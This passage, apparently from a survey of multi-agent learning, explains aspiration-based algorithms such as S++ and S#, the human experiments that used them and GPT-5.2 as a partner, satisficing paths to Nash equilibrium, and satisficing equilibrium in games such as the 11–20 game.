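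Exp3, a no-regret learner, did poorly, as did the other regret-minimizing algorithms. Crandall's 2014 paper explains why with an example that matches this report's prisoner's dilemma once the payoffs are multiplied by five. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 per round and always defecting earns 1.2. But regret is calculated as if the partner would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. By this measure, an agent that always cooperated could have earned 5 per round by defecting, so it has a regret of 2 per round, while an agent that always defected has none.

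Crandall proposed another measure, disappointment, which compares the agent's payoff with what its best expert would have earned, given how the partner would have reacted to that expert. No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner. For example, a partner might cooperate forever if the agent's first 100 moves match a secret sequence, and defect forever if they don't.

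One caveat to the rankings is that the researchers who built S++ also chose the other entrants. However, Crandall had earlier tested S++ in random games with three actions per player, and it performed well even when its information about its partner's payoffs was wrong. Large errors reduced Bully's payoffs substantially but those of S++ only slightly.

### What the aspiration level adds

In the table, removing the filter worsens the average rank of S++ from 1.2 to 6.4. Giving it simpler experts worsens the rank to 6.1, so the filter and the experts matter about equally. Good experts don't make up for a poor way of choosing among them. EEE, which usually follows the expert with the best record so far and occasionally tries another at random, ranked well below S++ even with a full set of experts.

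The filter also helps algorithms that don't satisfice. In 2014, Crandall added it, together with the overrides, to Exp3, EEE and another regret-minimizing algorithm called UCB1. Across ten games and twelve partners, all three had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. All three had done substantially worse without the filter, while the overrides usually made little difference.

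The benefit of aspirations in S++ therefore seems to come more from ruling out strategies with low potential payoffs than from stopping at the first one that is good enough. Crandall argues that algorithms without this filter cycle through many experts in the early rounds, which looks incoherent to the partner. An agent with fewer candidates behaves more consistently, so partners can model it and adapt to it.

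### One program, three kinds of behavior

S++ may be easy for a partner to follow from round to round, but even a designer who knows the whole program can't predict how it will treat an unfamiliar player. Crandall and colleagues illustrated this with the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or holds out. With the payoffs in Crandall's 2014 paper, each player gets 0.84 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 0.33 and the other gets 1.

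Against a copy of itself, S++ first tries to make the other player yield. When that fails, it switches to fair experts and both players end up yielding. Against Bully, it learns to yield while Bully holds out. Against a learning algorithm that remembers the last two rounds, it holds out until the learner yields. S, which lacks the filter, doesn't do this consistently because it doesn't hold out long enough to teach the learner to yield.

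An S++ agent can end up with 0.84, 0.33 or 1 in the same game, depending on its partner. Each result makes sense as a way of earning a high payoff, but the agent treats its partner fairly in only one of the three cases. The aspiration level concerns only the agent's own payoff, so nothing in the rule stops the agent from taking advantage of a partner who lets it.

This gives other designers a reason to build stubborn agents. Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in games of 50,000 rounds. But two stubborn agents can do badly against each other, and Bully ranked 20th on worst-case performance in games of that length.

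### Adding messages

S++ cooperates well with copies of itself. To test whether it also cooperates with people, Crandall and colleagues had participants play four games of at least 50 rounds each against S++, another learning algorithm or one another. They counted a round as mutual cooperation if the players followed the compromise that maximizes the product of their gains over their security values. In the prisoner's dilemma, that compromise is for both players to cooperate.

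S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. According to Crandall and colleagues, people cooperated among themselves about as often. The researchers suspected that both kinds of pair needed a way to talk.

S# lets the players exchange messages before each round. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't itself reduce a player's payoff or commit anyone to anything. Each expert has its own rules for choosing among 19 stock phrases. A trigger strategy begins by proposing its compromise and threatening to punish deviations. It praises a partner who complies. If the partner profits from a deviation, the strategy announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and then says it forgives the partner and renews the proposal.

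If the partner proposes a plan that could meet the aspiration level, S# considers only the experts that fit the plan. If no acceptable expert fits, it chooses as S++ would.

Partners can exploit both abilities. They could keep proposing cooperation and then defect, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who have broken earlier ones. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its plans, partly because revealing its plans makes it easier to exploit.

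### The studies with people

In all, 220 people played 472 games in three studies. The main results come from the last study, in which 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. The computer interface hid whether the partner was a person or S#.

Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# agents cooperated more often than either of these pairings. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as pairs that included a person did with messages.

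S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated its intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of its messages about the same as those of human partners, and many couldn't tell that it was a machine.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the advantage of S# pairs over human pairs to loyalty and honesty. Many people abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. S# usually did what it said because its messages came from the expert that was about to choose its moves. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as S# pairs if people had been as loyal and honest as S#. But the estimate assumes that the rest of their play would have stayed the same, which is unlikely in a game where each player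 reacts to the other.

A two-move plan is easy to state, but plans are harder to state when each round has several stages, as in the researchers' Block Game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and try to collect a valid set with a high total. An equal split can give each player 18 points. If they instead take turns getting the best set, each scores 40 in one round and 10 in the next, for an average of 25. Crandall (2015), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, had shown how to reduce such games to a choice among a few experts.

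In the Block Game, the algorithm could only announce plans in general terms, such as "Let's cooperate", and left the partner to work out the details. An early version of S# that sent messages but ignored replies still earned substantially more with people than it did without communicating. All these studies involved two players who knew the whole payoff table, and the researchers tested S# with people in only five games.

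### Which part of the message matters

The doubling could have come from the plans in the messages or just from having a partner that talks. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* by changing the messages and the selection rule separately. In their first experiment, 96 people played four games of 50 rounds, half of them against S# and half against EEE#. The two algorithms have the same experts and can send the same messages, but EEE# selects its experts the way EEE does. Each participant played against a courteous, a factual, a rude and a silent version.

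The silent versions earned less and got less cooperation from people than any of the others, including the rude ones. Among the versions that talked, S# earned more than EEE#. After a partner exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE#. EEE# often settled for outcomes that gave its partner far more than itself. People earned less with S# than with EEE#, but rated it about as highly when its messages were courteous or factual.

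S# and EEE# used the same experts and messages, so this comparison is some of the best evidence for the aspiration-based selection rule with human partners. The rule benefited the agent's owner, but a designer who cared about both players' payoffs might have preferred EEE#.

In the second experiment, 48 people played against S# agents, some of which could neither state plans nor understand them. Courteous messages without plans did not detectably improve payoffs, cooperation or people's ratings of the agent compared with silence. Participants also said they understood the agent's intentions better when it stated its plans. With 48 people, the study could have missed a small benefit from courtesy, but plans clearly accounted for much of the effect.

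### Language models as partners

Large language models can talk freely, without stock phrases or an aspiration level. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. Each participant played seven games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.

Without any chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Mutual cooperation rose from 45% to 81% of rounds with a single conversation, somewhat less than the doubling with S#. The participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were at a different university from those who played it in silence, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. However, the recruitment procedure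 and software were the same, and the gap is large.

Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with those of Crandall and colleagues and similarly conclude that communication can bring cooperation with machines up to human levels. People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2025 experiment by Niszczota and colleagues, in which communication increased cooperation with language models even in games played only once.

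They suggest that one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It nearly always opened by cooperating, followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first. But it was less forgiving than people and punished defections for longer. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

A partner therefore doesn't need to satisfice for messages to work, as long as its actions match its words. But the evidence for S# covers a wider range of games. *Playing repeated games with large language models* found that language models do particularly well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and less well in some others, so GPT-5.2 may not be as predictable in other games.

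S# and GPT-5.2 also connect their messages to their moves differently. In S#, the expert that writes the message also chooses the moves, so a designer can inspect the plan before the agent carries it out. GPT-5.2 has no such component and chooses each move based on the conversation and the history of play. The evidence that it keeps its word is that it did so in these games.

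## Learning rules that keep a best response and otherwise experiment

Aspiration learners and S++ compare their payoffs with a level that changes with experience. Other learning rules compare an agent's payoff with the best it could get against the other agents' current strategies. Under these rules, an agent that is already playing a best response keeps its strategy, while any other agent may switch to any strategy, even one with a lower payoff.

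In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) call a sequence of play that obeys this rule a satisficing path. Each step of the path is a strategy profile, which lists one strategy for every player. A strategy can be mixed, meaning that it gives a probability for each action. A player is satisfied if its strategy is a best response to the others' strategies at that step, and a satisfied player must keep its strategy at the next step. An unsatisfied player may keep its strategy or switch to any other.

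This is a stricter standard than Simon's. His house seller stops at an offer that is good enough, but a player on a satisficing path stops experimenting only when playing a best response. Aspiration learners can be content with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but players on a satisficing path cannot, because each would get a higher payoff by defecting. All players are satisfied only in a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is mutual defection.

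The stricter standard also requires more information. A win-stay, lose-shift player only has to compare its last payoff with a threshold, while a player on a satisficing path has to know what its other strategies would have earned.

### How best-response learning cycles

These rules let unsatisfied players choose actions that aren't best responses because players who always switch to a best response may never stop switching. Suppose player A plays rock and player B plays paper. B is winning and stays put, so A switches to scissors. B then switches to rock, A to paper, B to scissors, A to rock and B to paper, and the cycle repeats. The players never reach the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, in which both choose each action with probability one third.

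Cycles can also keep players away from an equilibrium that both would prefer. The game below works like an example in Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*. A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
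| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose A starts at Middle and B at Center. B gains by moving to Right, then A by moving to Bottom, then B by returning to Center, and then A by returning to Middle. They cycle through these four cells forever, with an average payoff of 1.5 each. No move out of the cycle raises the mover's payoff, so a rule that accepts any improvement, not just the best one, also gets stuck.

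A satisficing path can leave the cycle. At Middle and Center, B is unsatisfied and may move to Left, although this lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. A then gets 0 but could get 9 by playing Top. If A moves there and B stays at Left, both get 9 and neither has a reason to move again.

### What uncoupled learning cannot do

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a large class can avoid cycles in every game without such sacrifices. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoff functions, though they may depend on the player's own payoff function and on everybody's current strategies. Best-response learning and many other learning rules are uncoupled, since it is much easier to observe what others do than why they do it.

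Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that operates in continuous time is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if every game considered has exactly one. Under a deterministic rule of this kind, the current strategies determine how every player's strategy is changing at each moment. Smoothness means that a small difference in the strategies makes only a small difference to that change.

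One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 gets a point for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that it gains slightly more from differing from player 1 in one direction than in the other, player 1 must mix slightly unevenly in the new equilibrium to keep player 3 indifferent between its actions. Players 2 and 3 still mix evenly. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest at this uneven mix. But an uncoupled rule can't take player 3's payoffs into account, so it must also leave player 1 at rest there in the original game, where the equilibrium mix is even.

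When any two of the three players mix evenly, nothing pulls the third back to an even mix. The matrix that describes movement near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts. Small disturbances therefore can't die out exponentially, because that would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part.

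Hart and Mas-Colell never assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is that players lack information about each other, not that they lack rationality. They also list what uncoupled rules can still achieve. Such rules can converge in some families of games, including two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They can reach a correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which the players' choices may be coordinated. They can also stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time while repeatedly leaving it.

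Random rules fall outside the theorem too. Hart and Mas-Colell later found in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled rules can reach a Nash equilibrium if they combine random experiments with some memory. If a game has a pure equilibrium, players who recall the last two rounds can follow an uncoupled rule that is certain to reach one eventually. Keeping a best response and otherwise picking at random is also an uncoupled rule, because checking for a best response doesn't require knowing other players' payoffs.

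### A path from every starting point

Random moves can lead to a Nash equilibrium only if some sequence of permitted moves, called a satisficing path, leads to one. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) in effect showed that such a path always exists in two-player games, even though players who are already best responding can't move. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved in 2024 that one exists from every starting profile in any game with finitely many players and actions, and that it needs no more steps than there are players.

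Their proof builds the path as follows.

1. If the starting profile is not an equilibrium, at least one player is unsatisfied. Change the strategies of unsatisfied players so that they all remain unsatisfied and at least one satisfied player becomes unsatisfied as well. Repeat this for as long as it is possible. The number of unsatisfied players rises each time, so the process must end.
2. If no satisfied players are left, everybody is free to move. Switch all the players to an equilibrium at once. Every finite game has at least one.
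3. If some players are still satisfied, hold their strategies fixed. The unsatisfied players then face a smaller game among themselves, which also has an equilibrium. Switch them to it.

Step 3 satisfies every player who moves. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the players who were already satisfied stay satisfied. The movers can approach their new strategies through a sequence of profiles in which all of them are still unsatisfied. The satisfied players stay satisfied at each of these profiles, because otherwise step 1 could have continued. This means that a satisfied player can gain nothing by switching strategies at any point in the sequence. The possible gain changes continuously with the strategies, so it is also zero in the limit, when the movers play their new strategies.

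For example, suppose A defects and B cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A is satisfied, because defecting is its best response whatever B does, but B isn't. If B defects with probability 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, it remains unsatisfied because it could still do better by always defecting. When B defects with certainty, both players are satisfied and in equilibrium.

A rock-paper-scissors example from the conference slides of Yongacoglu and colleagues ends at step 2 instead. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A mixes evenly among the three actions, and B plays paper half the time and scissors half the time. B is satisfied because every strategy averages 0 against an even mix, but A isn't, because always playing scissors would average 0.5.

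If A switches to scissors, A becomes satisfied and can't move. B responds with rock, and the familiar cycle begins. On the path in the slides, A copies B's strategy instead. Both now average 0 although either could average 0.5 by switching to scissors, so both are unsatisfied and can switch together to the even mix, which is the equilibrium.

Moves that lower a payoff or pass up a gain help because they keep players free to move. A player who switches to a best response has to stay there until somebody else moves. After a poor choice, the player can move again, and others may become free to move too. Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest that algorithms could improve payoffs in the usual way most of the time and switch to random or even harmful moves when they detect a cycle.

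A designer responsible for only one agent may not want it to make these moves, because the theorem guarantees an equilibrium but not that the player who made it reachable will recover what it gave up. In the game with the payoffs of 9, B gives up one point and soon gains much more, but in rock-paper-scissors, A passes up half a point per round and ends up with an average of 0.

### Why a path is not an algorithm

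Yongacoglu and colleagues warn against reading their proof as a learning algorithm. In the proof, an analyst who knows the whole game chooses every move. In step 2, all the players jump to an equilibrium that somebody must already have computed, which can take prohibitively long. The moves also depend on everybody's payoffs and can change abruptly with the current strategies, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Hart and Mas-Colell's.

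Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee progress, because players are still on a satisficing path if the unsatisfied ones never move. The limit on the number of steps applies to the shortest route, not to the time players would need to find it.

Random search can find a path to a pure equilibrium when each player has finitely many strategies and such a path exists from every starting point. If every unsatisfied player picks one of its actions uniformly at random, the players always have some chance of following a path within a fixed number of steps, and they get another chance whenever they fail. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues proved that such players reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting point if and only if the game has these paths.

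In the game with the payoffs of 9, players who start in the cycle need 24 steps on average. Larger games can take far longer. If ten players with ten actions each are all unsatisfied, their chance of landing on one particular profile in the next step is 1 in 10 billion.

The 2024 theorem allows mixed strategies, and restricting players to pure actions can remove every path. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues give this example.

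| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is Top and Left, but players who start at Middle and Center never reach it, because one of them is always satisfied with an action that isn't part of it. At the start, A is satisfied and B isn't. If B moves to Left, A still gets 1, the most it can get, so A stays at Middle. If B moves to Right, B becomes satisfied and A becomes unsatisfied. A can then move to Top, but B stays at Right because it gets 1 from every column in that row.

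Mixed strategies solve the problem. If B plays Center 40% of the time and Right 60%, A could do better with Bottom and B by always playing Right. Both are then unsatisfied, so they can move to Top and Left together.

Ties cause the problem in this game. With two players, pure paths always exist if the game has a pure equilibrium in which at least one player would lose by switching to any other action. That condition isn't enough with three players. In another example, the only pure equilibrium gives each player 9, and any player who switched actions alone would lose, but no pure path reaches it from a profile in which exactly two players are satisfied.

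Mixed strategies make random search harder, however. There are infinitely many of them, so a random draw has no chance of hitting an exact equilibrium that requires particular probabilities. Learning algorithms therefore usually allow a tolerance, ε. A player keeps any strategy that earns within ε of a best response, which also makes allowance for errors in estimating payoffs. (A different way to relax the standard is to accept any of a player's k best actions.)

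A tolerance makes more profiles acceptable as endpoints, but it also stops more players from moving. Yongacoglu and colleagues couldn't extend their 2024 proof to cover a tolerance. Paths are known to exist for any tolerance in two-player games and in games where all players have the same role. Whether they exist in other games with three or more players is still open in the current version of the paper by Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, which cites research from 2026.

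### Algorithms with guarantees

Foster and Young's regret testing was an early algorithm of this kind. A player uses one strategy for a long period and occasionally tries other actions to estimate their payoffs. At the end of the period, the player compares its strategy's payoff with that of the best alternative. If the difference, called regret, is within a set tolerance, the player keeps the strategy. Otherwise it draws a new one at random.

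A player who uses regret testing doesn't need to see the opponent's actions or payoffs, or even know that an opponent exists. Foster and Young showed that in any finite two-player game, such rules can bring the players' behavior in each period as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium. In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2007), Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that the players' strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. Their version works in general finite games, and players base their actions only on their own past payoffs.

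Many multi-agent problems also have a state that changes with the players' actions, such as the positions of robots in a warehouse. Game theorists call these stochastic games, and a strategy, called a policy in this field, gives action probabilities for each state. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, studied symmetric stochastic games, where all players have the same role and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs. The agents see the state and their own payoffs, but not one another's actions.

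Symmetry makes it much easier to construct a path. Players with the same policy are in identical positions, so they are either all satisfied or all unsatisfied. The path starts with a group of players that share a policy. If the group is satisfied, an unsatisfied outsider copies its policy. If the group is unsatisfied, all its members copy an outsider. The group grows with each step until the players reach an equilibrium or all have the same policy. If they all have the same policy but aren't in equilibrium, they are all unsatisfied and can move directly to an equilibrium.

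Only the last jump in this construction needs a policy that nobody was using before. The construction therefore still works when designers restrict all players to the same finite grid of policies, if the grid contains an approximate equilibrium. Random search over the grid can then find that equilibrium. The proof for two-player games without symmetry doesn't work on a grid, so the 2021 paper gives an algorithm only for symmetric games.

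The algorithm divides time into long exploration phases. During a phase, every agent keeps its policy fixed, so each faces a stable environment while it uses Q-learning to estimate how well it could have done. Between phases, agents that are within the tolerance keep their policies, and the others sometimes draw new ones at random. If the phases are long enough and all agents use the algorithm, they reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability.

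The guarantee can require a lot of experience. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues simulated a similar algorithm in a game with two agents, two states and three actions. Each agent had nine deterministic policies, and only one of the 81 combinations was an equilibrium. The agents reached it more consistently in later phases, but the simulation ran for nine million steps (300 phases of 30,000 steps each).

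Allowing mixed policies makes the search space much larger. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, an agent in the same game has 66 ways to mix its actions in each state, which gives it 4,356 policies. Five such agents would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of policies. The agents must also begin and end their exploration phases together, which is easy to arrange for one company's robots but harder for agents built by competitors.

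When there are very many agents, each may be affected only by the distribution of the others' states. A driver, for instance, cares how many cars are on each road, not which cars they are. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) studies such games with finitely many players. Each agent runs a single-agent learning algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment.

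An agent in such a game may see only part of the overall state, so its estimates may be wrong even after long experience. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore aim for a subjective equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is within ε of the best according to that agent's own estimates. They proved that their algorithm leads to one when each agent can see its own state and the distribution of all the agents' states. But in a subjective equilibrium, several agents may be overlooking policies that would give them higher payoffs.

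### When the others follow different rules

These guarantees apply when all the players use the algorithm. Against an opponent who never changes strategy, a learner that can estimate its payoffs accurately will eventually find something close to a best response and keep it. An opponent who knows this can exploit the learner by committing to a strategy in advance, much as it could exploit a no-regret learner.

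An opponent who keeps changing strategy can prevent the learner from settling. An unsatisfied learner may switch to any strategy, so the rule itself does not keep the learner's payoff near its security level. A designer who wants the kind of protection SALT gives would have to add it separately.

Even when every player follows the rule, a designer may not be able to predict which equilibrium they will reach. In Chicken, two S++ agents both end up yielding. Two players who keep only best responses won't both keep yielding, because a player whose opponent yields does better by holding out. If they choose at random between the two actions whenever they are unsatisfied, they soon settle with one holding out and the other yielding. If they start with the same action, each is equally likely to be the one who yields.

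## Equilibrium when each player picks one of a few best actions

Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so players who accept only best responses can't settle on fixed actions. One solution is to let them randomize. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) instead lowers the standard each player's action has to meet.

An action's rank is one plus the number of the player's other actions that would do strictly better against the others' current actions. A best response therefore has rank 1, and a second-best action usually has rank 2. Each player i has a number kᵢ, and a combination of actions is a satisficing equilibrium if every player i's action has rank kᵢ or better. When every kᵢ is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium.

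In a game with two actions per player, a player with k = 2 can choose either action. All four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are therefore satisficing equilibria if both players have k = 2. If player A has k = 1 and player B has k = 2, A has to defect, but B can cooperate or defect. The concept is therefore more useful in games with more actions.

### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play a game with ten actions. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

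If one player requests 20, the other gets 39 by asking for 19, 20 by asking for 20, and 18 by asking for 18. The best response to any request above 11 is to ask for one less. No player can ask for less than 11, so the best response to 11 is 20. Best responses therefore cycle from 20 down to 11 and back to 20, so no two requests are best responses to each other and the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

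The second-best response to any request above 11 is 20, the largest possible request, which earns no bonus. With k = 2, a player facing such a request can therefore undercut it by one or ask for 20. Against 11, the top two requests are 20 and 19. Both players choose one of their top two responses in only three outcomes: (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). For example, (18, 19) fails because 19 is only the third-best response to 18, after 17 and 20.

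Pradelski and Tarbush argue that their concept explains how people play this game. The students did ask for large amounts, with 80% requesting 17 or more, but most chose 17 (32%) or 18 (30%). Only 12% asked for 19 and 6% for 20. The table shows how often two randomly paired students would reach a satisficing equilibrium, calculated from Arad and Rubinstein's percentages.

| k for both players | Equilibria among the 100 outcomes | Share of student pairs that reach one |
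|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 14% |
| 4 | 15 | 54% |

With k = 2, pairs reach one of the three equilibria slightly less often than the 3% expected if players chose at random. With k = 4, the concept covers more than half of all pairs with 15% of the possible outcomes. The mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium fits poorly, since it predicts that half of all requests will be 15 or 16, but only 7% were.

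The students' explanations suggest a different theory. Almost all who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning: many people will ask for 20, so others will ask for 19, so I should ask for 18. With 20 as level 0, requests of 19, 18 and 17 correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3. A student who asked for 17 was generally trying to best-respond to an expected request of 18, not settling for the fourth-best response to 20.

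Pradelski and Tarbush designed another game, the Halving game, in which the two theories make opposite predictions. Each of two players asks for 1 to 10 marbles and gets them, with two exceptions. If one player asks for half of the other's request, rounded down, that player gets 11 marbles and the other gets none. If one player asks for 1 and the other for more than 5, the first gets 1 and the second gets 4.

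If one player asks for 10, the other gets 11 marbles by asking for 5 and 10 by asking for 10, so asking for 10 is the second-best response. The only satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 is for both players to ask for 10. A player at level 2 or above asks for 5 or fewer, whatever a level-0 player does.

### Ranks and payoffs

An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, uses the previous chapter's payoff tolerance, ε, instead of a limit on ranks. The two give very different results in the 11–20 game. At (20, 20), either player could gain 19 shekels by asking for 19, so the outcome qualifies only if ε is at least 19. At (11, 12), the first player already has the bonus and the second could gain at most 8 shekels, by asking for 20, so an ε of 8 is enough. As ε rises from zero, (11, 12) and (12, 11) are the first outcomes to qualify, though only 4% of the students asked for 11 and none asked for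 12. When ε is just large enough for (20, 20) to qualify, 27 other outcomes also qualify.

Quantal response also depends on the size of payoffs. If every payoff in the 11–20 game doubled, a quantal responder with the same λ would choose its best response more reliably, but the ranking of its actions would stay the same. Pradelski and Tarbush use a ten-action game called Double or Dozen to separate quantal response from satisficing equilibrium, which agrees with approximate equilibrium in that game. For low values of k, raising k by one adds only one of the game's 100 outcomes to the satisficing equilibria. A quantal response, by contrast, gives every action some probability, including the worst.

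Ignoring the size of payoffs helps an observer who knows the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength. It also makes it harder for a designer to limit losses, because a second-best action can be nearly as good as the best or far worse. In the 11–20 game, the second-best response to a player who asks for 20 is to ask for 20 as well, which pays just over half as much as the best response.

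Ranks also depend on how an analyst divides behavior into actions. Suppose players could ask for 19 shekels in two ways, in coins or by bank transfer, with the same payoff. Both would be best responses to 20, so asking for 20 would drop from second to third place and (20, 20) would no longer be an equilibrium with k = 2. This is a practical problem for an agent that acts by writing text, since it can phrase the same offer in many ways.

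### How often an equilibrium exists

Pradelski and Tarbush's main existence result is that nearly all games with many players have an outcome in which one player plays a best or second-best response and everyone else plays a best response. The share of games without such an outcome shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

The proof uses randomly drawn games. For every combination of the others' actions, each possible ranking of a player's own actions is equally likely. A game with n players and m actions each has mⁿ outcomes. Each outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ, so a game has one such equilibrium on average. With many players, the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and nearly independent events. When the average is 1, the chance of no equilibrium is 1/e, or about 37%, so only about 63% of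 games have a pure Nash equilibrium.

If one player may use a second-best response, an outcome can qualify in n + 1 equally likely ways. Either every player plays a best response, or one of the n players plays a second-best response and the rest play best responses. The average number of qualifying outcomes rises to n + 1, and the chance of having none falls to about e^−(n+1).

The proof bounds the error in the Poisson approximation. With 30 players and two actions each, the bound implies that at most about 0.1% of games lack such an outcome. With ten players, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

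The player who doesn't play a best response can also differ from game to game, which matters to a designer who controls only one agent. If that agent will play either of its two best actions and every other player will play only a best response, about 86% of large games have an equilibrium. The same calculation gives 95% if the agent will play any of its three best actions. One flexible agent therefore makes an equilibrium much more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

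Some games have no satisficing equilibrium even when the standard is very low. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Each of three players picks 0, 1 or 2. Player 1's payoff is the remainder when the sum of the three numbers plus 1 is divided by 3. Player 2's payoff is calculated the same way but with 2 added to the sum, and player 3's with nothing added. The three payoffs are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The player who gets 0 would get 1 or 2 by picking either of the other numbers, so one player is always playing its worst action. The game therefore has no equilibrium even at k = 2, where each player only has to avoid the worst of its three actions.

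With fewer players, a moderate k is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Some games with two players and ten actions each have no equilibrium with k = 5, but every game of this size has one with k = 6. Each player then rejects at most 4 of its 10 actions against each action of the other, which excludes at most 40 of the 100 outcomes. Together the two players exclude at most 80, so at least 20 outcomes are equilibria.

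Pradelski and Tarbush also identify a class of games that always have a satisficing equilibrium. In an ordinal potential game, all players share a single ranking of outcomes, and any change of action that benefits the player who makes it moves the outcome up that ranking. The top outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium. If instead players' own rankings of their actions differ from the common one, but never place an action more than one position lower, the top outcome is a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2.

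For example, firms that each choose a production process may all want to avoid the processes that use the scarcest inputs. If they have identical preferences, this is a potential game. If each firm also prefers, other things being equal, to use the same process as a particular competitor, a pure Nash equilibrium may no longer exist, but a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 always exists.

### How much the concept rules out

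If an equilibrium concept allowed nearly every outcome, nearly every game would have an equilibrium, but the concept would predict little. Pradelski and Tarbush measure how sharp a prediction is by the share of outcomes it rules out. They prove that this share is close to 100% in most games with many players, even if players avoid only their worst action. When each player has ten actions, avoiding the worst one rules out an average of 65% of outcomes with ten players and 99.5% with 50. The number of players has to be large relative to the number of actions, because with ten players and 1,000 actions each, only about 1% of outcomes are ruled out.

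But there can still be many satisficing equilibria, even when they are a small share of all outcomes. When k = 2 for every player, a random game has an average of 2ⁿ of them. With ten players and ten actions each, that is an average of 1,024 equilibria among 10 billion outcomes. An observer who knows that the players will reach one of these equilibria can rule out almost every outcome and still have little idea what any particular player will do.

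The Traveler's Dilemma illustrates the problem in a game with only two players. In Pradelski and Tarbush's version, each player asks for a whole number of dollars from 2 to 11. If the requests are equal, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets the lower amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower amount minus $2. Each player can gain by asking for $1 less than the other until both ask for $2, which is the only pure Nash equilibrium, but people usually ask for much more.

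With k = 2, every pair of equal requests is a satisficing equilibrium, because matching the other player is the second-best response after undercutting by one. Equal high requests are therefore satisficing equilibria, but so is the Nash outcome of $2 each. Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that predicting what people do would also require a theory of how people select an equilibrium.

### Why real games may not be typical

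The results about most games weight every possible set of preferences equally. In a game drawn at random this way, a player's ranking of its own actions can change completely whenever another player changes its action. Real games usually have more structure. Drivers care how crowded a road is, sellers gain when a competitor raises its prices, and people in a large population may be affected by only a few neighbors.

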